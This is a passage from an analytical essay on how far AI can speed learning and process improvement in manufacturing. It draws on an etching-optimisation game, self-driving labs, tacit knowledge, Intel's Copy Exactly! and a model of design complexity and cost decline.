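Such short-loop tests can speed up learning about tenfold, but they require a measurement that predicts the final result. Researchers can find one in old records, as they did for HIV. People infected with HIV may not develop AIDS for many years, so trials of treatments used to be very slow. In the 1990s, researchers used a new test to measure the amount of virus in the blood (the viral load) in samples that 1,600 patients had given ten years earlier, and compared the results with what had happened to the patients since. Of those with a viral load below 500, more than 99% had survived for six years, against 30% of those above 30,000. Later trials confirmed that treatments which lowered the viral load also slowed the disease, so researchers could then judge a treatment by the blood test.

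The battery plant could try the same with cells it has already aged for months. If it kept the measurements from their first few days, a model might find a voltage pattern in them that predicts a short life. AI makes this search much easier. But a new electrolyte might age in a way that the old pattern doesn't capture, so engineers would still have to run some full-length tests to check that the pattern holds.

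Ordinary production records are another cheap source of evidence, since the main expense is the analysis, and the samples can be huge. Bohn and Lapré call the study of these records a natural experiment because engineers use variation that happens anyway. But if the plant fitted a new blade in the same week as it changed its foil supplier, the records alone may not show which change caused the faults. Engineers also cannot use the records to predict the effect of a machine or method that the plant has never used. They usually look for a possible cause in the records and then confirm it with a controlled test.

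Another method is evolutionary operation, in which engineers make changes during normal production that are small enough for the output to still be sold, and keep moving in whichever direction improves the results. Statisticians proposed it for factories decades ago, but Bohn and Lapré found little sign that factories had used it. Internet companies now use it routinely. AI might make it more attractive to factories by planning and interpreting the continual small trials it requires. Noise limits this method too, since detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many batches.

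### Simulation and learning before doing

Engineers can also run a test away from the production line, using a pilot line, a laboratory bench, a detailed computer model or a few equations. Each step away from the real plant usually makes results faster, cheaper and less noisy, but it also makes them less faithful to the plant. Sometimes a crude stand-in works well. One steel company found that water flows much like molten steel and used it in scale models to try out new equipment.

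AI has made some of the computer models far faster. A conventional simulation solves the equations of heat, flow or chemistry step by step, which can take hours or days. A surrogate model is a machine-learning system trained on the inputs and outputs of such a simulation to estimate the answer without solving the equations. One researcher told Nelson and colleagues that surrogate models made predictions at least 100 times faster, and in some cases up to 100,000 times faster. Another said that a fast model typically screens tens of thousands of candidate materials, a slow and accurate physics calculation checks about a hundred of the best, and experiments can then settle the cases that matter.

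The chip industry uses surrogates in much the same way. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a review of virtual chip development, lists a neural network that shortens circuit simulations and a machine-learning system that estimates the effects of variation in the production process. It also describes an agent that combines GPT-4 with other machine learning to work out the parameters of organic transistors. Such tools speed up calculations that engineers already did on computers. They reduce physical testing only if engineers trust the model enough to skip a trial.

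So far AI seems to replace experiments less often than it saves computing time. Of the 32 researchers in Nelson and colleagues' study, 17 said that AI saved computing time, but only 8 said that it replaced some experiments. Nine had not yet saved any resources in their own research, although they thought they might later. In terms of Amdahl's law, faster simulation mostly speeds up the thinking share of a round and leaves the physical share unchanged. However, the interviews show how many people mentioned a benefit and give little information about its size. Sixteen people also said that AI let them solve problems they couldn't solve before, a benefit that a measure of time saved would miss.

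Accuracy was the most common complaint, raised by 24 of the 32 researchers. One said the models are unreliable where data are sparse, whereas Newton's law of motion works for both a golf ball and a planet. Another, who used AI to judge the condition of machines from sensor data, couldn't tell whether a model would still work on a slightly different machine or material, but could give a definite answer with a physics-based model. Some of the researchers combine the two approaches, using machine learning only to correct the errors of a physics model, which may make their predictions more reliable outside the range of the data.

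How much a company can learn away from the production line therefore depends on how well science explains the process. *Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology* (Pisano, 1996) compared conventional drugs, which companies make by chemical synthesis, with biotechnology drugs, which living cells produce. "Learning before doing" means solving a process's problems in the laboratory before production begins, rather than learning by doing in the plant. More emphasis on laboratory research went with faster process development for conventional drugs but not for biotechnology drugs.

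Chemists understood their reactions well and had reliable rules for how heat and mixing change in a larger vessel, so an experiment in a flask could predict much of what would happen in the plant. Biotechnology was a young field with few such rules. Cells might grow well in a small laboratory vessel and poorly in a production tank, and the engineers could find out why only at full scale.

By this reasoning, AI should reduce physical testing most where good theory already exists, and least in new processes, where the need to learn is greatest. AI might also help build the missing theory and so move a process closer to the chemical case. But as Bohn and Lapré point out, going from rudimentary to complete knowledge of an advanced process often takes years, because hundreds of variables interact. Comparing two values of a setting may be enough to show whether it raises or lowers yield, but a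 full quantitative account needs elaborate experiments that vary many settings together, and these need time on the equipment.

### Engineers against algorithms in a simulated etching task

A controlled comparison from the chip industry shows where algorithms save tests and where they waste them. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), from the chip-equipment maker Lam Research, turned a common engineering problem into a game. Players had to find settings for a machine that uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide. They chose values for 11 inputs, such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, which together make up a recipe. A successful recipe had to meet targets on six measures of the result at once.

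The machine was a computer simulation, which the team had adjusted until it broadly reproduced real experiments. Each recipe cost $1,000 in pretend money, and each batch another $1,000, in line with real costs. The player who reached the target for the least money won. Only about 0.003% of random recipes met the target, so players were unlikely to reach it by luck.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. All made quick progress at first, in the rough-tuning stage, then slowed down in the fine-tuning stage, where correcting one measure often spoiled another. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress. The best of them reached the target for $105,000, which became the benchmark.

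The team then tried three Bayesian optimisation algorithms, which make a statistical estimate of how the settings affect the result and use that estimate and its uncertainty to choose the next recipe. The algorithms started from 32 random recipes and were given no knowledge of plasma physics. Each algorithm made 100 attempts, and the team stopped any attempt that reached the expert's cost. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the expert. The team let one attempt continue past the expert's cost, and it reached the target at $739,000.

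The algorithms did much better when the expert engineer went first. In this "human first, computer last" arrangement, the algorithm received the engineer's early results and a narrower range for each setting, then chose every later recipe. The team tested five handover points, from A (the earliest) to E (the latest).

| Algorithm | Attempts that beat the expert, without help | Attempts that beat the expert, with handover at point A |
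|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 43% |
| 3 | 11% | 42% |

At point A, a handover was still more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. Point C was the best handover point for all three algorithms. With a handover there, algorithm 3 reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, about half of what the expert had spent alone. Later handovers cost more because the expert was by then paying for fine-tuning tests that the algorithm could have chosen better.

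Much of the expert's contribution was narrowing the ranges to search. About 0.27% of random recipes within the narrower ranges met the target, 90 times the share in the original ranges. The algorithms were better at the end of the search, when many settings had to change together. The engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes, partly so they could explain the results. Kanarik and colleagues think engineers may find it hard to accept a recipe they don't understand, or to let an algorithm make moves that look wasteful.

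Halving the cost does not necessarily halve the time. The engineers sent an average of four recipes per batch, at $5,000 a batch, so at that rate $105,000 pays for 21 batches. The algorithms sent one recipe at a time, at $2,000 a batch. A combined cost of $52,000 could therefore cover from 10 to 26 batches, depending on how much of it the engineer spent. A few extra batches hardly matter if each takes a day, but if each takes 12 weeks, the plant would want an algorithm that plans several tests at once instead of one that tests a single recipe at a time.

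The game was also easier than real work in some respects. Its results varied very little when a player repeated a recipe, whereas Bohn's plants had so much noise that testing a single batch often led to the wrong conclusion. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a talk by one of the study's co-authors, describes the simulated machine as "not precisely predictive" of a real one. The benchmark comes from a single game played by one engineer. When the team repeated the exercise with other engineers' data, the savings depended on which engineer they paired with which algorithm.

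The result may understate what newer AI can do in the early stage. Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with some built-in engineering knowledge could take over sooner. The language models of 2026 were trained on a great deal of published physics and chemistry, which the algorithms in the study lacked, so they might do some of the rough tuning themselves. The study gives less reason to think they could skip the last tests. Near the target, small interactions among the settings decide the outcome, and Kanarik and colleagues argue that engineers will always need fresh data there to correct their starting model.

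### Self-driving laboratories and the step to production

A self-driving laboratory uses a similar algorithm to control real equipment. Software chooses each experiment, machines carry it out and measure the result, and the software chooses again. This can save time by reducing the number of experiments and by running each one sooner. A published acceleration factor may include either effect or both.

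The factor also depends heavily on the baseline. In the etching game, random search would need about 33,000 recipes on average to meet the target. The algorithm that spent $739,000 used fewer than 400, so it was more than 80 times as efficient as random search. But it cost seven times as much as the expert, so by that comparison it failed. Comparisons with random search are irrelevant to a factory with experienced engineers. The robotic chemistry system in the biomedical study ran experiments about 43 times as fast as a person, but that factor doesn't measure how well the system chose them.

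*Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* makes an unusually direct comparison between an algorithm and a human experimenter. It describes a system that grows thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, by sputtering, which knocks atoms off a solid target so that they settle on a heated surface. An algorithm searched for the best combination of temperature, power, argon flow and oxygen flow, and the researchers then extracted a simple growth rule from the results. To test whether people could use what the algorithm had found, an experimenter repeated the search by hand, without optimisation software. The experimenter varied the four settings one after another and nearly matched the algorithm's best film on a measure of disorder after 58 runs.

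The experimenter worked within a strategy that came out of the earlier search, so the comparison isn't fair. But it suggests that a self-driving laboratory can produce knowledge that people can reuse. This may be more useful to a manufacturer than a single good recipe, because a rule about how temperature and oxygen interact could give engineers a starting point on another machine, where the original recipe would probably need changes.

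Moving from the laboratory to the production line is often the hardest part. A laboratory may coat a coin-sized sample under steady conditions, while a factory coats kilometres of foil on machines that heat up, wear out and differ from one another. Bohn and Lapré discuss the steel-wire maker Bekaert, which had a central research laboratory. On average, the factories that used the laboratory's results improved more slowly, because its small-scale equipment was too different from theirs and the stages of the real process affected one another. Bekaert therefore did most of its experiments on a special production line inside its home factory. Those tests cost more, but their results were more likely to hold in production.

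The battery plant can estimate how much time a self-driving laboratory would save by counting the rounds that still need the real line. Fixing the earlier fault takes six rounds of 20 weeks, or 120 weeks. If the laboratory replaces four of them with one-week rounds, the fix takes 44 weeks, and the speed-up is 2.7. Making the laboratory ten times faster would save less than four more weeks. But if the laboratory's recipe behaves differently on the line and the engineers need two extra rounds there to correct it, the fix takes 84 weeks, and the speed-up falls to 1.4.

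## Knowledge that is not written down

A laboratory recipe can fail on the production line because nobody recorded everything that made it work. The line also depends on unrecorded knowledge. An operator at the battery plant may run the cutter more slowly on one supplier's foil, or recognise a worn bearing by its sound, without ever telling an engineer. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people use but have not written down and may be unable to write down. According to Bohn (2005), in *From Art to Science in Manufacturing*, Polanyi pointed out that a technology may not work properly without it.

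AI systems learn from text, images and measurements, so they begin without most of this knowledge. What they can do about it depends on why nobody has written it down.

| Kind of knowledge | On the battery line | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | An operator knows that one supplier's foil needs a slower cutter, but nobody has asked | Question operators, search messages and shift notes, and store the answers where others can find them |
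| Recordable at a cost | An engineer can tell from a voltage curve that a cell will fail, but would have to go through thousands of curves to explain how | Learn the pattern from curves the engineer has labelled, so that nobody has to state the rule |
| Bodily skill | A fitter feels when a new blade sits correctly | Train a robot on recordings of movement and force, or help engineers redesign the blade holder so that fitting it takes no special touch |

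The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge slightly differently. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* calls knowledge relational if it is tacit "for no deep reason", for example because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what another person needs to know. The operator's and the engineer's knowledge are both relational. The fitter's touch is somatic knowledge, which the publisher's summary of Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* illustrates with people's ability to balance on a bicycle without being able to describe how. Collins thinks somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle, since a scientist might describe a movement that the person making it can't.

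Collins adds collective knowledge, which people get from living in a society. He argues that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable. An inspector makes a similar judgment when deciding whether a scratch on a battery casing matters. Collins saw no way to make such knowledge explicit by building gradually on what was then known. But he wrote before language models had learned many social conventions from text, so AI may have more of this knowledge than he expected.

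Physical skill is still difficult for AI. In robot-control tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, newer models made progress at keeping a four-legged robot standing, balanced and walking. When the models used low-level methods to handle objects, they produced some useful movements but rarely completed a whole task.

### Copying a laser and copying a factory

Tacit knowledge makes a working process hard to copy. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) draws on accounts by scientists at several laboratories of their attempts to build a new gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The hard part was passing an even electrical discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure without causing an arc. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether a laboratory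 had succeeded, because the laser either worked or didn't.

The online profile *Collins* quotes the main result of Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, which is that no scientist built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact, and nobody succeeded with information from a go-between.

Collins later concluded that much of this knowledge was relational, meaning that the builders could have written it down if they had known what the others needed. An AI adviser with only the published papers would have started with the same information as the unsuccessful scientists, although it might have worked out some of the missing details from physics. An AI system that could also question the builders and look at their equipment would have had a much better chance of succeeding.

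Intel had similar trouble when it moved chip processes from its development plant to its factories. According to its technical journal (Intel, 1998), yield dropped so predictably after each transfer that the company called the dip the "Intel U". Engineers used to treat transfers as a chance to change equipment and improve recipes. With one generation of chips, each factory learned much the same things on its own. With the next, a reliability fault delayed a new factory by three months, and reaching equivalent yields took about a year.

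The causes could be very hard to find. Barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water affected the results, and in one case the length of a cooling hose, which few engineers would think to include in a recipe, had a catastrophic effect.

Intel's solution, called "Copy Exactly!", was to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the number of bends in a pipe. Engineers could make an exception only if copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming benefit. They compared the new plant with the old one at four levels: inputs such as gas flow and temperature, the result of each step, small test structures, and the finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting another setting, because that could upset something nobody was measuring.

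Two factories then opened with the same yields as the development line, and later plants routinely matched it from the first wafer. Intel reported these results itself and had no plant using the old method for comparison, but opening with matching yields is a large improvement on a year of catching up. Copying also made faults easier to trace. When one transfer produced a subtle fault in the chips' metal lines, engineers checked the few known differences and within a week found a typing error in a recipe.

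Faults are easier to trace when two plants are nearly identical, partly because engineers have fewer combinations of differences to check. If the plants differ in 100 ways, engineers may have to consider 4,950 pairs of differences that could cause a fault together, compared with ten pairs if the plants differ in only five ways.

The method lets a company add factories without first finding out which details matter. But it restricts improvement, because engineers can't try their own settings in one plant and have to introduce every change at all sites together. The executive who introduced the method says in STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk transcript, that it "drives a lot of our people nuts". Intel advised against using it while developing a new technology, because development requires experiments.

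Identical plants would also give AI less to learn from. If every plant has a hose of the same length, no amount of production data will show that the length matters.

### Stages of knowledge about a process

Bohn describes what a manufacturer knows about a process as a network of causes and effects. Each variable is a point, and each known effect of one variable on another is a link. When a process is new, many points and links are missing. The manufacturer adds them as it learns, and manufacturing gradually moves from art towards science.

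At the "art" end, people can tell a good result from a bad one but know little more, and each worker follows a personal method. Later they know which actions work but not why. That may be enough for routine production, but it makes faults hard to trace. At the "science" end, they know the causes, can write complete procedures and get consistent results. At the battery plant, a skilled operator might at first adjust the slurry by eye. Engineers might then find a mixing time that works, and later learn that it works because it breaks up clumps of a particular size. Knowing this would help them adjust the mixing time when they change suppliers.

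Bohn traces this change at Beretta, an Italian gunmaker about 500 years old. Rework (fixing parts that don't fit or function) fell from about 80% of all work around 1810 to 0.5% under the computer-controlled production of the late 1980s. Beretta went through six major changes of production system in that time, and each took about ten years to absorb because machines, jobs and organisation had to change together. AI could help engineers fill in the network faster, but even with better knowledge, Beretta would still have had to install the machines and retrain its workers.

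A plant can also write detailed procedures too early. Bohn argues that a process step works badly if its procedures are stricter than people's knowledge of it justifies. An AI system could write detailed instructions for a new battery line in minutes. But if nobody yet knows how humidity affects the slurry, operators who follow those instructions exactly may make worse cells than operators who use their own judgment. Copy Exactly avoids this problem by keeping conditions the same across plants, so a procedure that worked in one should work in another even if nobody fully understands it.

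### Faults that appear only in use

Some gaps in knowledge show up only once a machine is running in a factory. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examined two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own plants. One checked the dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. Factory users found 27 faults that were serious enough to fix and that engineers later diagnosed. Of these, 22 surprised both the users and the developers.

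| When the information behind the fault became available | Surprise faults |
|---|---|
| It existed in the factory during design, but the designers didn't know it | 5 |
| The designers knew it but did not use it | 10 |
| It arose only after the machine was installed | 7 |

The component placer, for example, used a camera to find metal patterns on each board, but sometimes failed on light yellow boards. The developers had received only green samples and had never asked about other colours. The factory staff knew that colours varied but didn't realise this mattered. An AI system that interviewed the staff or looked through photographs of past boards could plausibly have caught this fault.

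The ten faults in the middle row are harder to prevent, because the designers already had the relevant facts. In one case, they knew the factory used solder paste, but in their own tests they held components in place with adhesive tape to avoid the cost of complying with hazardous-materials rules. In the factory, the mounds of paste pushed some components sideways. To predict this, someone would have had to think about how a component's leg lands on the side of a small mound.

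von Hippel and Tyre argue that designers may face an unfeasibly large number of such interactions. A board has a colour, weight, stiffness, chemical composition and many other properties, and which of them matter depends on design choices that keep changing. Cheap AI thinking makes a wider search more practical. Suppose engineers list 200 properties of the factory and its materials and 100 features of the machine, which makes 20,000 possible pairs. No design team would discuss them all, but an AI system could. If it wrongly flagged even 2% of them, though, the engineers would have 400 false alarms to investigate, some of them with physical tests.

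The faults in the last row came from things people did after installation. In one case, engineers made a coating on the boards thinner for an unrelated reason, and the laser in the checking machine began to read the wrong surface. No one could have found this in the factory's records during design, because it hadn't happened yet. Even if AI had prevented the other 15 surprise faults, these 7 would still have occurred, although AI might have diagnosed them sooner.

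The sample is small and comes from one company. It also leaves out faults still undiagnosed at the time of the study, and those may have been the hardest to predict. But most of the mismatches that existed from the start were discovered within a month of installation, so running a machine can reveal them quickly. Where people try to diagnose a problem also matters. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, found that different settings give problem-solvers different clues, ideas and resources. An AI system that sees only the machine's error log may therefore miss a clue that is obvious to someone standing beside the machine.

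### Learning that stays in the plant

A plant can also keep what its workers learn without writing much of it down. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used detailed production records to study a large carmaker's assembly plant that had just started making a redesigned car on a rearranged line with new equipment. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Syverson is a professor, average defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks, which at a steady rate means halving about every three and a half weeks. After that, they fell much more slowly.

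A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers were probably less experienced on average, and they had trained by watching the first shift for a week. But they began with a much lower defect rate than the first shift had at its start, and their rate stayed slightly lower for the rest of the year. Defects also rose only slightly when workers were absent. The same workstations tended to have problems on both shifts, even though different people worked at them. This suggests that most of what was learned was built into the line and its routines. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge.

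Each team at the plant was responsible for five consecutive operations and wrote its problems on a whiteboard. Managers visited about every two weeks and worked out solutions with the team, such as moving tools or changing the order of operations. The next shift benefited from the changes even if nobody explained the reasons for them.

AI could speed up parts of this system. If problems arise evenly between visits two weeks apart, an average of a week passes before a manager discusses each one. Software that read the whiteboards daily could remove most of that delay. The software could also direct attention to the worst workstations, since 20% of them accounted for 90% of the defects. But someone would still have to move the tools and build more cars to see whether the change had worked. A plant that already fixes its problems quickly also has less to gain.

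The learning also transferred less well to new products than to new workers. When the plant introduced other versions of the car, they had many defects at first, even though all the versions shared a platform. Defects on the existing cars also rose briefly, because the new versions took up people's attention. Records from the first version might have helped an AI system predict some of these problems, but the new designs brought others that the first version hadn't had.

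### How far AI can capture this knowledge

The best argument that AI will remove this barrier is that recording work has become cheap. A battery plant can film its operators, log every machine setting and transcribe conversations at shift changes, and AI can search all of it. In field studies of office work such as customer support, AI advice has also passed some expert practice on to novices. But a fitter who seats a blade by touch doesn't leave the kind of written record that support agents create when they type their answers.

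Much factory knowledge is also recorded in forms that AI developers can't easily use. If the battery maker opens a second plant with a different foil supplier, its engineers may run dozens of trials to adjust the coating and leave the results in spreadsheets and emails. The next plant may then repeat many of the same trials. An AI system could combine the old results, but only if someone had noted which foil, humidity and settings each trial used. Managers of a plant launch have little reason to spend their budget on records that will only help the next launch.

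Companies may not want to share what they do record. *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, a test by a mechanical engineer, suggests that machine shops around the world have very valuable training data on old hard drives. This data would pair engineering drawings with the instructions that computer-controlled machines used to make the parts. AI developers would need access to these files, but a shop may see them as its main advantage over competitors. Workers may also be reluctant to explain their methods if they expect AI to replace them.

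AI models are getting better at understanding shop-floor work, but they were still unreliable in small tests in 2025 and 2026. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025) drew on experience machining prototype rocket-engine parts to test models on a basic manufacturing task. Every model tested in April 2025 failed at the physical reasoning, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had become better at interpreting images.

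Andy's more recent test included Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Each model had to plan from an engineering drawing how to make a part on a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. The test used two parts, and software scored each plan on roughly 30 to 50 criteria, such as the order of operations and the position of each cut. Models sometimes planned simple work well, but none produced a fully working plan for the harder part.

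The models consistently avoided metal bars that were long enough for the part but left too little for the machine to grip, and they usually planned rough cuts before fine ones. But they sometimes confused two dimensions or left out support for the free end of the part. Without that support, the part can bend under the tool, which spoils every later cut. Asking the models to check their own plans didn't improve the scores, even with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

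Small errors matter because a plan usually has to be right at every point. If a model has a 98% chance of passing each of 40 independent checks, it gets the whole plan right only 45% of the time. At 99.5% per check, it succeeds 82% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore suddenly turn an unsafe planner into a useful one. Real errors are not independent. One forgotten support can cause several failures, so learning one skill could fix several at once. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results may already understate what AI can do.

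Even a perfect record of what people know would leave out causes that nobody has discovered. Interviewing every engineer at Intel before the first failure would not have revealed that the cooling hose mattered. AI can look for accidental differences between machines, but engineers would still have to test any suspected cause.

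## Complex products and processes

Causes such as Intel's cooling hose are hard to find partly because a chip process offers so many places to look. BCG and SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a report by a consulting firm and the American chip industry's trade association, counts 400 to 1,400 steps for each wafer, depending on the product. A chip has to come through all of them, so the success rates multiply. If a process has 500 steps that fail independently, and each goes right 99.9% of the time, the yield is

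Y = 0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

or 61%. At 99% per step, fewer than 1% of the chips would work. At 99.99%, the yield would be 95%.

In real processes, some steps carry little risk of ruining the product. Kiel University's lecture notes *Process Integration* give about 400 steps for an older memory chip, but the process includes 158 measurements, which seldom ruin a wafer. The notes suggest that 200 steps may be more realistic for the calculation, which gives a yield of 82% if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. New processes still start with much lower yields. The same course's *Summary to: Chips on Wafers* calls 29% a good yield for starting production, which is a failure rate of about 0.25% per step if spread evenly over 500 steps.

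A single bad step can cause a large loss, which engineers can recover by fixing that step. Suppose one of the 500 steps works only 80% of the time and the others 99.9%. Making the bad step as reliable as the others raises the yield from 49% to 61%. After that, making any one step perfect adds only 0.06 percentage points. To reach 95%, engineers would have to make about 450 of the 500 steps perfect or cut the failure rate of every step tenfold.

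A gain of 0.06 points is too small to detect in the final yield. If yield varies between batches by 5 points, as on the battery line earlier, the standard formula gives a required sample of more than 100,000 batches of each version. Engineers therefore have to judge such a fix at the step itself, for example by counting the particles the step leaves behind. AI can help by watching all 500 steps closely when a plant has too few engineers to do so. But testing the fixes still requires equipment. In a chip plant that can run 50 six-week experiments at a time, testing 450 fixes with one experiment each takes at least 54 weeks, even if AI plans all the experiments in a day.

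The multiplication also assumes that steps fail independently. But as the chip newsletter SemiAnalysis points out, slight variations in individual steps can add up to a failed product. A change that improves one step can also cause problems at another, which makes improvements harder to find.

### How links between components slow improvement

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. A product or process consists of n components, which can be parts or production steps, and its total cost is the sum of their costs. Links show which components a change to one component would affect. On the battery line, a thinner foil might change the cost of coating, drying and cutting as well as that of the foil.

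The cost falls through repeated attempts at improvement, and every attempt follows the same procedure:

1. Pick a component at random, say the foil.
2. Find all the components whose costs depend on it. Here they are the foil itself, coating, drying and cutting.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the changes if the new costs add up to less than the old ones. Otherwise keep the old design.

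The other components stay as they were, so the total cost falls whenever this sum falls.

With a single component and new costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, one random attempt in ten improves on a current cost of 0.1, and an improvement brings the cost down to 0.05 on average. At 0.05, only one attempt in twenty is an improvement. After t attempts the average cost is 1/(1+t), so each halving of the cost takes about twice as many attempts as the one before.

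Links make success rarer. When the costs are already low, a change that affects four components helps only if all four new costs come out low together. The general result, after many attempts, is

C ∝ t^(−1/(γ·d*))

C is the total cost, t is the number of attempts so far, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. When the component's cost is low, the chance that a random new version costs less than c is proportional to c^γ. Halving the component's cost therefore halves the chance that the next version will beat it if γ = 1, and cuts that chance to a quarter if γ = 2.

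The symbol d* stands for design complexity. If a change to any component always affects the same number of components, counting itself, d* is that number. Usually the number varies, and a component can get cheaper in more than one way. Coating, for example, can get cheaper through a change to the coating machine, which might affect six components, or through a change to the foil, which affects the four in the example above. Changing the foil is quicker, so coating gets a 4. Every component gets a number in this way, and d* is the highest of them, because the component that improves most slowly eventually makes up most of the cost.

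To halve the cost, the total number of attempts has to grow by a factor of 2^(γ·d*).

| γ·d* | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Attempts needed to halve it twice | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 4 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times | 29% |
| 3 | 8 times | 64 times | 21% |
| 6 | 64 times | 4,096 times | 11% |

If a plant has made 100 attempts, it needs 800 in total to halve its cost when γ·d* is 3, and 6,400 when it is 6. The row for 3 is close to the common experience-curve learning rate of 20%, if attempts grow in proportion to output. Having more components prolongs the slow period at the start but does not affect the exponent. A product with a thousand loosely linked parts can therefore improve as steadily as one with ten.

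If one component is much harder to improve than the others, it eventually accounts for most of the total cost. The total cost then stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly when an attempt to improve that component succeeds. It falls more smoothly when several components are equally slow to improve.

The model is hard to test because nobody records attempts, and γ is difficult to measure separately. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested it indirectly on 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. In about 100 of the most-cited patents for each technology, they counted six words that tend to signal conflicts between parts, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word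 count was 0.56, which explains roughly a third of the variation. The measure is crude, and the study concerns the performance of products rather than the cost of making them. But the correlation is in the direction the model predicts, and it stayed positive in all 20 random selections of about half the technologies.

### More attempts

Suppose AI lets a plant make ten times as many attempts a week from the start. In the model, the plant then reaches any given cost in a tenth of the time, however complex the product is. How much lower its cost is on a particular date depends on complexity. The cost is 54% lower when γ·d* is 3 and 32% lower when it is 6. If AI instead speeds up test rounds by a factor of 1.56, as in the battery example with tenfold faster thinking, the cost is 14% lower when γ·d* is 3 and 7% lower when it is 6.

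A tenfold increase is plausible mainly for attempts that engineers can make on a computer. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives an example from chip lithography, the step that prints a pattern by shining light through a mask. Software alters the shapes on the mask to compensate for distortion, following a recipe that engineers write. In the study, a language model edits the recipe, runs a commercial tool to find the remaining errors and edits again, without using a wafer. Even these attempts use resources, and the benchmark allows only ten runs of the tool per case.

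Etching a real wafer costs far more than running software. For that reason, according to Kanarik and colleagues, engineers typically develop a process by testing only about a hundred of potentially many trillions of combinations of settings. Choosing the settings faster doesn't reduce the cost of each wafer.

Links between components also reduce the share of attempts that engineers can test by computer. Suppose they have reliable simulations for 80% of the components, and each change affects a random selection of them. If a change affects one component, they can judge 80% of attempts by simulation. If it affects three, all three need a simulation, and the share falls to 51%. With six, it falls to 26%. A company could therefore have good models of most of its process and still have to run most of its trials on the production line.

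Simulation also saves less as the costs it can reduce shrink. If it cuts the cost of nine out of ten equally expensive components by 90%, while the tenth needs physical trials and its cost stays the same, the total falls by 81%. The tenth component then makes up more than half of the remaining cost, so further progress depends mostly on the trials.

### Better attempts

The model's attempts are random, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better by using science and experience. In the etching game, for example, one engineer's narrower ranges made a random recipe 90 times as likely to succeed.

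How long such an advantage lasts depends on how it arises. If AI rejects nine out of ten bad ideas before anyone tests them, and keeps all the good ones, the plant needs about a tenth as many real trials. This has the same effect as making ten times as many attempts, and the cost then keeps falling along the old curve. When γ·d* is 3, each halving of the cost takes eight times as many attempts as the last, so AI would have to become eight times as selective each time to keep the number of real trials per halving constant.

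The gain would be larger if AI lowered γ itself. McNerney and colleagues say that γ reflects how effective inventors are as well as how hard the problem is. If d* is 3 and better ideas bring γ down from 2 to 1, halving the cost takes 8 times as many attempts instead of 64 times as many. They also note that the form of the curve could change if designers build on the current design, as engineers usually do, instead of drawing a new one at random.

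Some evidence suggests that language models can choose trials sensibly in a simple case. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 to tune a process in a simulated reactor that builds up a thin film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. The film stops growing once each gas has had enough time to react, so the task was to find two exposure times that were long enough without wasting time. The models could draw on the general principle but had no data on the particular process.

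The models reported success in all but one of the runs, after an average of about 5 to 26 trial films depending on the process and the starting point. But they could stop too early. When GPT-5 began a slow process with exposures that were far too short, it stopped at an average of 86% of the full growth. Repeated runs on the same problem also gave noticeably different answers. Adjusting two settings that follow a well-understood principle is much easier than adjusting a line of 500 steps, but the models used that principle to choose their trials, which the algorithms in the etching game could not do.

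### Fewer links

Engineers can also change the links. With γ at 1, if a redesign cuts d* from 6 to 3, halving the cost takes 8 times as many attempts instead of 64 times as many. The economist Koen Frenken told MIT News that companies and governments should fund research to simplify existing technologies, so that people learn faster how to improve them, as well as research to invent new ones. Jessika Trancik, who helped create the model, calls the aim "design for rapid innovation".

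On the battery line, engineers could add a cleaning station after the cutter so that they can try new types of blade without affecting assembly. The station costs money and takes up space, so it would make each cell more expensive at first. The procedure in the model would reject this change because it accepts only changes that lower the cost immediately, but an engineer or an AI system that plans ahead might accept it.

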